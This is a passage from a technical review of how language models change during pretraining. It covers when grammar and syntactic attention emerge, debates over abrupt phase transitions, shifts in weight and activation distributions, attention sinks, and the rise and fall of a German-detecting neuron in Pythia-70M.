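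OLMo-1B, which predates OLMo 2, took longer. Its accuracy rose at 2 billion tokens, a second adjustment followed at 4 billion, and it levelled off only near 33 billion, about eight times as many tokens as Pythia-1B took. But OLMo-1B trained on 3 trillion tokens, so 33 billion is only 1.1% of its run. BLOOM-1B, a multilingual model, had improved on agreement by 6 billion tokens, though by different amounts in languages such as English and Arabic, and levelled off by about 55 billion.

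All of these figures describe what the models predict. The hidden state may separate singular from plural earlier than the outputs do.

### Attention follows syntax before grammar improves

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, including Naomi Saphra, applied her argument about timing in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) by looking for an internal change that comes before the rise in grammar scores. They trained BERT models on books and Wikipedia with three random seeds and tracked the attention heads during training.

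Their measure relies on dependency parsing, which links each word to the word it modifies, its parent. In "builds ugly nests", "ugly" links to "nests" and "nests" links to "builds". For each attention head and each word, Chen and colleagues found the other word with the largest attention weight in either direction. The head was right if this word was the parent. For each type of link, such as adjective to noun or object to verb, they then kept the head that was right most often. The final score is called the unlabeled attachment score, or UAS:

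UAS = words whose parent the selected head finds / all words

The score was computed on 1,000 documents from the *Wall Street Journal*. Choosing the best of many heads raises the score even for a random network, so the change in the score during training is more informative than the score itself.

To date a change, they looked for the step t with the sharpest upward bend, which is the step that maximises

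[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

where f is the score and Δ a fixed interval. Every curve has such a point, even a gentle one, so the formula can date a bend without showing that it is sharp.

In all three runs, however, UAS rose almost entirely within a brief window, at the start of a steep fall in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Chen and colleagues call the start of this rise the structure onset. UAS then levelled off while the loss continued to fall. The capabilities onset, when accuracy on BLiMP began to climb, came shortly afterwards. On some groups of items, accuracy had dropped at the structure onset before it improved.

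This order fits the idea that syntactic attention helps to produce grammar, but one thing can precede another without causing it. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the attention pattern during training by adding a term to the loss:

L = L_masked + λ Σ γ(i, j)

The sum runs over pairs of words with a syntactic link, and γ(i, j) is the largest attention weight between them in any head. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives the results after 100,000 steps, averaged over three seeds. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks, and each model was trained further on them before being tested.

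| Treatment of syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP accuracy | GLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern removed both onsets and lowered the grammar score. When Chen and colleagues shifted the structure onset in other ways, such as by suppressing the pattern temporarily, the capabilities onset still came after it. These results are much stronger evidence than the order of events in a normal run. But the paper's claim that syntactic attention is necessary for grammar is too strong. The suppressed models kept about 70% of the normal models' gain over the 50% expected from guessing, and Chen and colleagues accept that models eventually find other ways to represent some of the same abilities.

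More syntactic attention didn't mean better grammar. Promoting it left BLiMP accuracy at 0.74 and made the model worse on every other measure. Among 25 BERT models that differed only in their random seed, those with more syntactic attention (higher UAS) were no better at grammar. Syntactic attention seems to matter as a step in development, but its final strength is a poor guide to a model's grammatical ability.

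The penalty affected more than syntax. Syntactic links often join neighbouring words, and in the suppressed models the nearest words no longer received most of the attention. Part of the damage to grammar could therefore come from weaker use of local context in general. The suppressed models relied on longer contexts, and their loss began to drop sharply at about step 6,000, well before the usual fall. Chen and colleagues call this reliance on longer contexts an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention.

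The results depended heavily on when the penalty was lifted. Lifting it after 3,000 steps gave slightly better models than normal training, although this advantage was no longer significant after longer runs. Lifting it during the change at step 6,000 gave the worst models. If the penalty lasted much longer, UAS never spiked.

### Left-to-right models

BERT uses the words on both sides of a given word, while models like Pythia use only the words before it, so it was not obvious that the same sequence would appear in them. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, adapted the UAS measure to three Pythia models, with 70, 160 and 410 million weights, and to small GPT-2 models that they trained themselves. They dated each rise by the first checkpoint at which the score passed a set threshold. This method is less sensitive to small fluctuations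 than looking for the sharpest bend, but the date depends on the threshold.

In Pythia, UAS passed the threshold at around 512 million tokens (step 256), and BLiMP accuracy rose immediately afterwards. In the GPT-2 models, BLiMP accuracy began to improve at about 4 million tokens, paused between 32 and 64 million, when syntactic attention formed, and then rose again. Some of the gain therefore came before syntactic attention and may have come from token and word-pair statistics.

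Aoyama and Wilcox also repeated the suppression experiment on two-layer GPT-2 models. The stronger penalty kept UAS low throughout, while under the weaker one UAS rose briefly and then fell toward zero. After the point where the pattern normally forms, the unpenalised model had the highest BLiMP accuracy and the strongly penalised model had the lowest. This extends the causal result to left-to-right models, although only very small ones.

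Aoyama and Wilcox were mainly interested in human reading. People read surprising words more slowly, so a model's surprisal can help to predict reading times. In three of four collections of reading data, these predictions were best around the time specialised attention heads formed, and became worse with further training. No single head was clearly responsible. The researchers switched off heads one at a time and correlated the effect on reading-time predictions with how specialised each head was, but no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests. However, suppressing syntactic attention during training reduced the later decline. The change in attention therefore seems to redirect what the model learns next, beyond what individual heads contribute at the time.

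### Grammar first in an artificial language

In natural text, it is hard to tell exactly which rule a model has learned. *A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by using an invented language. A small grammar generates patterns of parts of speech, such as adjective, subject, verb, object. Further rules decide which words can go together, so that a man can walk but a telephone cannot. The language has 900 things and people, and 18,000 properties, divided among ten classes.

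The model was a small GPT-style transformer trained on new sentences at every step. Most of the training was on writing valid sentences, and the rest was split between unscrambling sentences and writing sentences that contain given words.

The model produced grammatical sentences after about 100 steps, but its choice of words was still poor. At about step 1,000, when its grammar reached its best level, its ability to match subjects, verbs and objects jumped from almost zero to nearly perfect. Performance on the other two tasks rose sharply soon afterwards. Its accuracy at matching descriptive adjectives to the right things stayed near 10%, the rate expected from guessing among ten classes, and began to improve steadily only after about 10,000 steps.

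Lubana and colleagues explain the last stage with percolation theory, which describes how scattered links suddenly join into one large network. Each sentence links a thing to a property. With E things and K properties, a large connected cluster appears once the share of possible links present in the data passes roughly

p_c ≈ 1 / √(E K)

One class in the language has 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold is only about 400 of 162,000 possible pairs. Above this threshold, a model could in principle use the pairs that connect two words to infer that an unseen pairing of them is valid. As the theory predicts, adding more descriptive properties delayed the improvement for descriptions and left the rest unchanged. This supports the percolation account, but percolation is an analogy for learning and doesn't describe how any neuron or weight changes.

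Unlike English, the artificial language has a grammar that is tiny compared with its vocabulary, so a model can learn the grammar from very few sentences. The experiment shows that general rules can come first and make narrower skills possible, but it can't show how long each stage should take on real text.

### Is the change abrupt?

Many researchers call these rapid improvements phase transitions, by analogy with water freezing. Critics object that a gradual improvement can look sudden because of how researchers measure or plot it.

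Accuracy counts each item as right or wrong, however small the difference in probability between the correct and incorrect sentences. Suppose a model's preference for the correct sentence grows steadily on every item and crosses zero on all of them at once. Accuracy would then jump from 0% to 100%, even though the model had improved at a constant rate. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many abilities only seem to appear suddenly because of metrics like this.

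Chen and colleagues therefore switched to continuous scores. They replaced UAS with the average attention weight on syntactic neighbours, and BLiMP accuracy with p / (p + p̄), where p is the probability of the correct sentence and p̄ that of the incorrect one. Both rises remained clear. The second measure is an S-shaped function of the difference in log probability between the two sentences. But if this difference grew steadily from zero, the measure would rise fastest at the beginning and then slow down, so the S-shape couldn't create a late jump.

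A continuous metric can also be misleading. Lubana and colleagues give the example of adding 10 and 11. Average error per digit gives the answers 22 and 11 the same score, although 22 is much closer to the correct answer, 21. In their experiment, the jumps appeared in the loss as well as in accuracy.

A plot against training steps can exaggerate a change if the weights move especially far during the steps when it occurs. Chen and colleagues therefore redrew their curves against the size of the weights, the weights' distance from their starting point, and the approximate length of the path the weights had travelled. The jumps appeared in all three plots.

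The Pythia results are less clear, because how sudden the rise in agreement accuracy looks depends on the axis. The rise happens between steps 64 and 2,000, only 1.4% of the run, so it looks almost vertical on a linear axis. On a logarithmic axis it looks more gradual, because the number of steps increases about thirtyfold over that period.

Training progress in different models can't be matched by step count or token count. The table shows when syntactic attention rose in three settings, with missing step or token counts calculated from batch size and sequence length.

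| Model | Training steps | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 20,000 | 2.6 billion |
| Two-layer GPT-2, batches of 4 sequences | about 4,000 to 16,000 | 16 to 64 million |
| Pythia, batches of 1,024 sequences | about 256 | 512 million |

Pythia needed at least eight times as many tokens as the small GPT-2 to reach the transition, but far fewer steps. The models differ in other ways, but Aoyama and Wilcox also found that changing the batch size of a GPT-2 model shifted the transition. They concluded that its timing depends on the number of both tokens and steps.

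Pythia's learning rate increases until warm-up ends at step 1,430, in the middle of the rise in agreement accuracy, and this increase affects the shape of the curve. The learning rates for steps 513 to 2,000 sum to about 13 times the total for the first 512 steps. Most of the weight movement in the first 2,000 steps can therefore take place after the bend at 1 billion tokens (about step 512).

The end of warm-up is unlikely to be the cause, however. In BERT, warm-up ended at step 10,000 and syntactic attention rose about 10,000 steps later. In Pythia, syntactic attention rose at around step 256, long before warm-up ended. Lubana and colleagues kept the step size constant and still saw sudden improvements. Warm-up probably affects when and how steeply grammar scores rise in Pythia but doesn't trigger the rise.

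A smooth average can hide sudden changes. If a hundred skills each appear suddenly but at different times, their average will rise smoothly. In Chen and colleagues' models with suppressed syntactic attention, the overall loss fell gradually after the change at step 6,000, while the ability to use contexts of different lengths appeared in a series of jumps, from the longest to the shortest. In normal BERT training, these jumps seemed to coincide, but the checkpoints at that stage were too far apart to be sure.

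*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) searches for such changes without deciding in advance which skills to test. Its method, POLCA, splits the change in loss on each token into contributions from different directions in which the weights move. It then groups tokens whose contributions follow similar curves. In several groups, the tokens shared a grammatical construction. In one, the next word was "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause, and the group's contribution to the loss dropped suddenly. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "my brother, a doctor". Along the same direction, the loss on similar-looking phrases, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way, though usually by less.

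The ordinary loss on these groups of tokens changed smoothly. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss showed sudden changes only very early in training. The later jumps that POLCA finds therefore occur along single directions of weight change. Movement in other directions can offset them, so the model's predictions for those tokens may still improve gradually.

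## How the distributions of weights and activations shift

Anyone can plot a histogram of all the weights in a matrix for every public checkpoint, without first choosing a skill to measure, as a grammar test requires. Similar summaries exist for activations, and together they show when some large changes happen inside the model.

### Weights leave their Gaussian shape

Pythia's weights start out with a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve). *Basic facts about language models during training*, a 2023 post from the AI safety company Conjecture, tracks how this distribution changes in models with 19 million to 1.3 billion weights, using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The distribution of the MLP weights changed shape within the first few thousand steps and seemed stable by step 20,000. The distributions of the attention heads' query, key and value weights changed later and fairly suddenly, at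 about step 20,000 (14% of the run). The weights in the matrix that writes the heads' output into the hidden state stayed close to Gaussian throughout.

The new shape is closer to a logistic distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a Gaussian. In a Gaussian distribution, about 63 in a million weights lie more than four standard deviations from the mean, compared with about 1,400 in a logistic one. Neither distribution fits the trained weights well, though. Conjecture found that most of the weights still looked roughly Gaussian, while the tails were even heavier than logistic ones.

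The singular values of the MLP matrices, which measure how strongly a matrix stretches its input in different directions, changed sooner. In a random matrix they decline slowly and evenly. By the first checkpoint after initialisation, they roughly followed a power law, with a few directions much stronger than the rest, and they changed little afterwards. This fits the gradient calculation, in which many neurons move along a few shared directions, but the singular values don't identify those directions.

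Conjecture suggests that the weights adapt to the frequencies of tokens, a few of which are extremely common while most are rare. The timing fits, since the loss falls steeply in the same period, as the outputs come to match token frequencies. But much else changes then too. Training a model on text in which all tokens are equally common would be a good test, but Conjecture did not do this.

The overall size of the MLP weights grew quickly, peaked between steps 20,000 and 40,000, and then declined, though less in larger models. Conjecture hypothesises that the weights start out too small for the task and that weight decay shrinks them again once the model has found a good solution. The model might compensate by raising the scaling factors in its normalisation layers, to which weight decay usually doesn't apply. Both ideas are plausible but untested. Conjecture also suspected that this decline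 was linked to the change in the distribution's shape, but the shape had changed long before the weights' size peaked. It also guessed that warm-up might end near step 20,000, which was wrong.

### Comparing activations at two checkpoints

Large changes in the weights may have little effect on what a layer computes, so other studies compare activations. They run the same text through two checkpoints and measure how similar the results are. For a single neuron, the correlation between its activations at the two checkpoints is enough. For a whole layer, a common measure is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA. Let A be a table with one row per token and one column per unit, with each column's mean subtracted, and let B be the same table at another checkpoint. Then

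CKA(A, B) = ‖AᵀB‖² / (‖AᵀA‖ ‖BᵀB‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1. It is high when tokens that resemble each other at one checkpoint also do so at the other.

CKA doesn't depend on which unit encodes which feature. For example, suppose a layer has two units and receives four tokens: a German and an English word about sport, and a German and an English word about music. At the first checkpoint, unit 1 is +1 on German and −1 on English, and unit 2 is +1 on sport and −1 on music. At the second checkpoint, the units have swapped roles. CKA between the checkpoints is exactly 1 because the similarities between the tokens' activations haven't changed, but the correlation between each unit's activations at the two checkpoints is 0.

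*Tending Towards Stability* (Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery, 2024) uses CKA, a similarity measure, to compare activations at checkpoints of five Pythia models with those in their final state. These activations are the vectors that each attention or MLP block adds to the hidden state, not those of single neurons. After 20% of training, the average similarity in the 2.8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 for MLP blocks and 0.7 for attention. In the models with 70 and 160 million parameters, it was only about 0.5. Earlier layers settled sooner in every model, and the larger models had higher average similarity because more of their later layers had settled too.

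They also looked at how many directions each block's output matrix uses. For this they took the effective rank, which is

exp(−Σ p_k ln p_k)

where p_k is the k-th singular value divided by the sum of all of them. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4, while shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6. Layers with a high effective rank tended to settle early. For MLP matrices, however, this correlation fell from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.11 in the largest, so effective rank explains little about MLP blocks in larger models.

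The larger models may also have settled sooner because they train with lower learning rates, which by itself would make their checkpoints more alike. Diehl Martinez and colleagues did not separate this effect from faster learning. Their 20% mark, at step 28,600, is also late by the standards of early training, since it is twenty times the length of warm-up.

In *Triple Phase Transitions*, Nakagi, Tada and colleagues (2025) gave a seven-billion-weight OLMo 2 model written descriptions of film scenes and correlated its layer 25 MLP activations across checkpoints. The activations were very similar within each of three training periods but differed considerably between periods. The boundaries lie near 10 billion and 300 billion tokens, or about 0.3% and 8% of the run.

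Nakagi and colleagues identified the periods from other measurements. They used the model's activations to predict the brain activity of six people who had watched films and drama series in a scanner. In the first period, the predictions became more accurate and the model's scores on question-answering tests rose. In the second, the scores stalled and the predictions got worse. In the third, the scores rose sharply and the predictions recovered slightly. Two other models went through the same periods, but only in languages they had learned well.

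The activations change at the same boundaries, which is fairly good evidence that the model reorganises internally. The reorganisation is probably clearer in layer 25 than in most layers, because the researchers chose this layer partly for its large changes between checkpoints. The study also has no OLMo 2 checkpoints from before about one billion tokens, and Pythia-1B had already made much of its progress on subject–verb agreement by that point.

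### The ranking of neurons keeps changing

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, tracked individual neurons in larger numbers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each MLP block consists of many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends every token to a few of them. The researchers scored each neuron's importance for a type of text, such as code or medicine, by the size of what it adds to the hidden state:

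importance of neuron i = ‖c_i‖ √( Σ_t [p(t) a_i(t)]² )

Here c_i is the neuron's output weights, a_i(t) is its activation on token t, and p(t) is the weight that the router gives the neuron's expert on that token (zero if the expert isn't used). In six finished models, ablating the tenth of neurons that scored highest for code brought performance on two programming tests almost to zero, whereas ablating a random tenth did far less damage.

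They then ranked all neurons in a layer by importance and compared the rankings across checkpoints. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same.

| | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer | 64 | 32 |
| Neurons per expert | 1,024 | 8,192 |
| First checkpoint | 20 billion tokens | 200 billion tokens |
| Last checkpoint | 5,033 billion tokens | 1,100 billion tokens |
| Neuron ranking, adjacent checkpoints | 0.94 | 0.84 |
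| Expert ranking, adjacent checkpoints | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Neuron ranking, first to last checkpoint | 0.34 | 0.45 |

Each step changes the order only moderately, but the changes add up, and the final ranking is very different from the first. Comparing only whole experts from one checkpoint to the next would miss much of this change.

Neurons could gain or lose importance simply because the router sends their expert more or fewer tokens. To test this, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues looked for cases in which at most 5% of the routing load moved between experts but the neuron ranking still changed, with a correlation below 0.90. Each case was one type of text in one layer between two adjacent checkpoints. They found 267 cases, and 231 met both conditions again on fresh text. In all 267, shifts among the neurons within an expert outweighed shifts between experts. The largest changes were also unlikely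 to be noise, since 89% of the top 1% in OLMoE went in the same direction on fresh text.

Neurons can therefore reorganise while routing loads stay almost the same. Routing could still be a cause elsewhere, since the 267 cases are only about 4% of the total. An expert can also keep the same load while receiving different tokens. Over the whole OpenMoE run, routing changed a great deal, with a rank correlation of only 0.19 between the experts' first and last loads.

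These checkpoints provide little information about the very beginning of training. OLMoE's first checkpoint is 0.4% of the way through its run, and the next ones are about 150 billion tokens apart on average. OpenMoE's first checkpoint is 18% of the way through its run.

### Silent neurons and sparsity

ReLU neurons that are inactive on all text, and therefore cannot learn, are called dead. Voita and colleagues (2024) described dead neurons in language models, but only after training had finished, so their results cannot show whether a neuron died during warm-up or much later. The timing of neuron death in early training remains poorly documented.

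Pythia's GELU neurons cannot die in this strict sense, so the number of inactive neurons depends on the threshold chosen for inactivity. If pre-activations start with a standard deviation of 0.45, as in the earlier estimate, about 3.5% of GELU activations lie within 0.01 of zero at initialisation, whereas with ReLU half would be exactly zero. A study therefore needs to measure activations at step 0 and use the same threshold throughout to show that training makes them sparse.

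The evidence on the hidden state is better. In Conjecture's Pythia models, the distribution of its entries also lost its Gaussian shape within the first few thousand steps. Most entries clustered tightly around zero, while a few became far larger than any weight.

### Massive activations and attention sinks

These very large values are called massive activations, although they are entries of the hidden state, not neuron activations. By the usual rule of thumb, an entry is massive if it exceeds 100 in absolute value and is at least 1,000 times the median. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) found them in many trained models, including Llama 3, Mistral and Falcon. They typically occupy the same few positions in the vector regardless of the text, and often occur on the first token.

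In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked massive activations in nine Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median, because the smallest models never reach the usual thresholds. There were no massive activations at step 0. By the end of training, the ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the one with 1.4 billion weights and 3,200 in the largest.

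The course of the ratio depended on the layer. In the first few layers and the last one or two, it peaked within the first 60,000 steps and then fell. In the middle layers, it was still rising when training ended. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues fitted both patterns with one curve:

f(t) = A e^(−λx) ln x + K, where x = γt + t₀

The curve accounted for 98% of the variation on average. Since each layer has its own five constants and the data are smooth, this fit describes the data well but doesn't explain them, and the researchers leave open why the curve has this shape.

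Conjecture had reported a general rise followed by a slow decline, without the continued growth in the middle layers. However, Conjecture plotted the largest value itself, while the other study plotted the ratio of the largest value to the median. That ratio can keep rising while the largest value falls, if the median falls faster.

Massive activations appear together with attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first, that receives a large share of a head's attention regardless of its meaning. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) dates both to around step 1,000 in the Pythia models with 410 million and 6.9 billion weights, close to when most sparse features begin to form. The date is approximate because of the gaps between checkpoints there.

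At the same time, the hidden states in the middle layers became compressed, meaning that most of their variation lay along a single direction. A single very long vector can cause this. If the first token's vector has a length of 100 and 99 other tokens have vectors of length 1, the first accounts for 99% of the total squared length. The same imbalance can distort CKA. In a layer that produces a massive activation, the score may be high mostly because of the first token, even if the layer's effect on all other tokens has changed.

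*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) describes how normalisation links the large entry to the sink in finished Llama and Qwen models. If a hidden state has one entry of 1,000 and 511 entries of about 1 or −1, dividing by the root mean square, 44.2, leaves one entry of 22.6 and 511 entries of about 0.02 or −0.02. The attention heads then receive almost the same vector whatever the first word was, so they can easily learn to direct attention to it.

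Gu, Pang and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million weights under varied training settings in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). They counted a head as having a sink if the first token received more than 30% of its attention on average. Under their standard settings, sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 of 20,000, well after learning-rate warm-up ended at step 100. In Pythia, sinks appeared at about step 1,000, before warm-up ended, so the end of warm-up is unlikely to trigger them. Sinks appeared later and were weaker with a lower learning rate, and they disappeared with too little training data.

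Weight decay had a strong effect too, although not a steady one:

| Weight decay | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 (standard) | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.01% | 5.24 |

Gu and colleagues attribute sinks partly to the softmax function, which forces each head's attention weights to add up to 1. Even when no token is useful to a head, its attention must go somewhere. Attention to the first token adds little to the head's output because the vector copied from that token is small. When they replaced softmax with a function without this constraint, no sinks appeared in models with up to one billion parameters.

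*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) disputes this account and attributes sinks to massive activations, because sinks appear only in the layers after the one where the first token's vector becomes large. But the order of layers in a finished model is weak evidence about causes. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites an experiment in which a change to training suppressed massive activations but sinks remained. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), models with Pythia's 410-million-weight architecture developed both sinks and massive activations during training, and adding a gate to the attention output weakened both. Most likely, softmax creates the need for a sink, and models usually, but not always, form one through massive activations.

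In the affected layers, the input to the MLP at the first position is nearly constant, so a neuron's activation there depends very little on the word. Including first tokens can distort a comparison of the neuron's activations on German and English text, so it is safer to leave them out.

### Why a distribution cannot identify a neuron's function

A weight histogram doesn't show how the weights are arranged, and a neuron's function depends on that arrangement. Shuffling the weights within each matrix of a trained model would leave every histogram unchanged but almost certainly ruin the model's predictions.

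Heavy tails in a histogram of a whole weight matrix could come from a few unusually large weights in each neuron, or merely from differences in scale between neurons. For example, suppose every neuron's input weights are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in half the neurons and 1.32 in the other half. The combined standard deviation is 1, and about 1,250 weights in a million lie beyond four standard deviations, close to the 1,400 expected from a logistic distribution. Only measurements on separate neurons can distinguish the two causes, and the same is true of activations.

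The distribution of weights can also settle long before the directions in the weight matrices do. Conjecture listed the 20 tokens most closely associated with the strongest directions in each MLP matrix and compared these lists with those of the final model. The lists still made no sense long after the distribution of weights had changed shape. Close matches appeared only late in training, and even the readable lists drifted in meaning. Conjecture warns that such lists may be a poor way to measure when directions settle, so the timing of the late matches is less certain than that of the early change in shape.

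The mixture-of-experts study offers firmer evidence. At each OLMoE checkpoint, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues selected the most important 6.25% of neurons for each type of text. After 20 billion tokens, two samples of the same type shared 71% of these neurons, while samples of different types shared 21%. The gap stayed between 48 and 50 percentage points for the rest of pre-training. By this measure, the neurons were as specialised after 20 billion tokens as at the end, although the ranking of individual neurons had changed almost completely.

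## Single neurons followed from checkpoint to checkpoint

Importance rankings show that neurons gain and lose influence during training, but not what they respond to. To learn that, researchers have to measure the same neurons at each checkpoint. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues, 2023) tracks a neuron in Pythia-70M that separates German from English. In several Pythia models, Kong and colleagues tracked neurons whose pre-activations differ widely between similar inputs, and linked these neurons to grammar.

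### A neuron for German text

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) searched language models for single neurons that track a property of the text. In early layers, many individual neurons responded to several unrelated short token sequences. Broader properties, such as whether a text is Python code, often seemed to have a dedicated neuron. One of these neurons, L3N669 in Pythia-70M, responds to German. The label means neuron 669 in layer 3, which is the fourth of the model's six layers because numbering starts at zero.

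Quirke and colleagues measured how well each neuron in the model separates the two languages. They collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English text, and trained a probe on 16,000 of them. The probe has only one input, the neuron's activation a:

P(German) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ka + b)))

Training the probe sets k and b. The probe classifies text as German when the probability is above one half, so it places a threshold on the activation. If k is negative, the neuron is less active on German than on English, but it still counts as a detector.

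The other 4,000 activations served as a test, scored by

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of German activations the probe labels correctly, FP is the number of English ones it labels German, and FN is the number of German ones it misses. Suppose there are 2,000 activations in each language, and the probe labels 1,800 of the German ones and 200 of the English ones German. F1 is 3,600 / 4,000, or 0.90. A probe that labels every activation German scores 0.67, so a useless neuron can score well above zero.

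F1 and contrast measure much the same thing. If the activations in both languages followed bell curves of equal width, F1 scores of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.97 would correspond to contrasts of about 2.1, 2.6 and 3.8.

All the text came from European Parliament proceedings, so the German and English samples match well in subject and style. However, the probe compared German only with English, so it can't distinguish a neuron that responds only to German from one that responds to every language except English.

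### Translating checkpoint numbers into steps

The paper gives checkpoint numbers for events but not training steps. The researchers thank the developers of TransformerLens, a software library whose *transformer_lens.loading_from_pretrained module* accepts a checkpoint by its position in the list or its step. If the paper's numbers are positions counted from zero in the list of 154 checkpoints on EleutherAI's *pythia 70m* page, checkpoint 10 is step 512 and checkpoint 20 is step 10,000.

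This conversion is an inference, but a fairly safe one. EleutherAI added the checkpoints up to step 512 in April 2023, and Quirke and colleagues did their work that summer. They also suggest that warm-up may partly explain the changes they saw around checkpoint 10. That makes sense only for the newer list of checkpoints, because the older models had one only every 1,000 steps, which would put checkpoint 10 at around step 10,000, long after warm-up.

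| Checkpoint number | Step | Share of training | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 512 | 0.36% | Most German detectors are at their best |
| 13 | 3,000 | 2.1% | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.90 |
| 15 | 5,000 | 3.5% | Most other detectors have become much worse |
| 20 | 10,000 | 7.0% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by 0.4% |
| 30 | 20,000 | 14% | L3N669 reaches an F1 of 0.97 |
| 100 | 90,000 | 63% | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German by over 10% |

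The paper's graphs space the checkpoints evenly, although the first ten intervals cover 512 steps in total and the next five cover almost 4,500. The detectors therefore formed much faster than they disappeared, even though the two changes look about equally steep.

### Detectors that formed and disappeared

At some point in training, 229 of the model's 12,288 neurons (almost 2%) reached an F1 of at least 0.85. Sampling error can't explain so many, because with 4,000 test activations it changes an F1 of 0.85 by only about 0.01. Most of the 229 became good detectors around step 512 and had lost much of this ability by step 5,000. L3N669 instead kept improving until about step 20,000.

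The gradient calculation suggests a reason for this pattern. The model's opposite errors in German and English text push many neurons toward separating the languages. Once the model can separate them, this push weakens and other gradients take over. Neurons can also still change considerably after step 512. Because the learning rate was still rising, the rates for steps 513 to 5,000 add up to about 45 times the total for the first 512 steps.

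This explanation remains untested. Quirke and colleagues say they don't know why the detectors form so early or why most of them vanish. They compare the detectors with neurons that Ranadive and colleagues found in image classifiers in 2023, which each responded to one class of image and also appeared early and later faded. But ablating those neurons did more damage while they were selective, whereas ablating most of the German detectors made no noticeable difference to the loss on either language.

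That doesn't prove the detectors were useless. The researchers ablated them one at a time, and if dozens of neurons carry the same signal, the others can make up for the loss of any single one. Ablating all of them together at step 512 would be a better test. The paper also plots these ablation effects only at every tenth checkpoint, so it has no measurements between step 512 and step 10,000. Most of the detectors had already faded by step 10,000.

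In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) trained probes to identify the language of a text from the hidden states of BLOOM-560M, a larger, multilingual model. Between steps 1,000 and 10,000, the probes did well in every layer. By step 400,000, accuracy had fallen to 57% in the first layer and had also dropped in the middle layers, but not in the last ones. As in Pythia, information about language was widespread at first and later became confined to part of the model, though the decline came much later. Because each probe used a whole hidden state, the results can't show which neurons changed.

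More closely spaced checkpoints would help to date the rise and fall of the Pythia detectors. The 2026 model *pythia 160m seed42 dense*, a new run of the 160-million-weight architecture, has 59 checkpoints between steps 512 and 5,000, compared with four in the original suite. Its creators made it to study a different skill, but anyone could repeat the German probe on it.

### Ablation effects grew long after the contrast

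Quirke and colleagues measured how much the model depends on L3N669 by replacing the neuron's activation on German text with its average activation on English text. The effect is the percentage increase in the model's loss on the German text.

The neuron had already reached an F1 of 0.90 at step 3,000, but at step 10,000 the loss rose by only 0.4%. By step 90,000 the rise was over 10%, a large effect for a single neuron. If the normal loss were 3.0, a 10% increase would multiply the model's typical probability for the correct token by e^(−0.3), or 0.74, while a 0.4% increase would multiply it by 0.99.

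Better detection can't account for the 25-fold growth in the ablation effect between steps 10,000 and 90,000, because F1 rose only from 0.90 to 0.97 between steps 3,000 and 20,000. The neuron's activations may all have grown in proportion, which would increase the effect of ablation without changing F1, since F1, like contrast, doesn't depend on scale. The neuron's output weights could also have grown, or later layers could have come to depend on it more.

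Separating direct from indirect effects helps to distinguish these possibilities. The neuron affects the token scores directly through the vector it adds to the hidden state, which is carried along to the readout. It also affects them indirectly, because the attention heads and neurons in the two remaining layers receive that vector as part of their input. Let L(u, v) be the loss when the neuron's direct contribution uses activation u and the later layers respond as if its activation were v. If a is its actual activation and m its English average, then

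total effect = L(m, m) − L(a, a)

direct effect = L(m, a) − L(a, a)

indirect effect = L(a, m) − L(a, a)

To find the direct effect, the researchers stored the outputs of the later layers from a normal run, then ran the model again with the neuron ablated and those stored outputs put back in. For the indirect effect, they left the neuron intact and used later-layer outputs stored from an ablated run. The two effects needn't add up exactly to the total, because the final normalisation and the softmax are nonlinear.

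On German text, both effects were large. The direct effect comes largely from raising the scores of common German tokens. The researchers took the 200 most frequent tokens in each language, excluding numbers and punctuation, and removed those on both lists, leaving 188 per language. For each token v, they calculated c · w_v, where c is the neuron's output weights and w_v is the token's readout row. This product is how much one unit of activation changes the token's score, before normalisation. The average was strongly positive for the German tokens and stayed close to zero throughout training for the English ones.

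This agrees with the gradient calculation for output weights, so part of what L3N669 does is shift the model's predictions from general token frequencies toward German ones.

### How three-token sequences came to depend on the neuron

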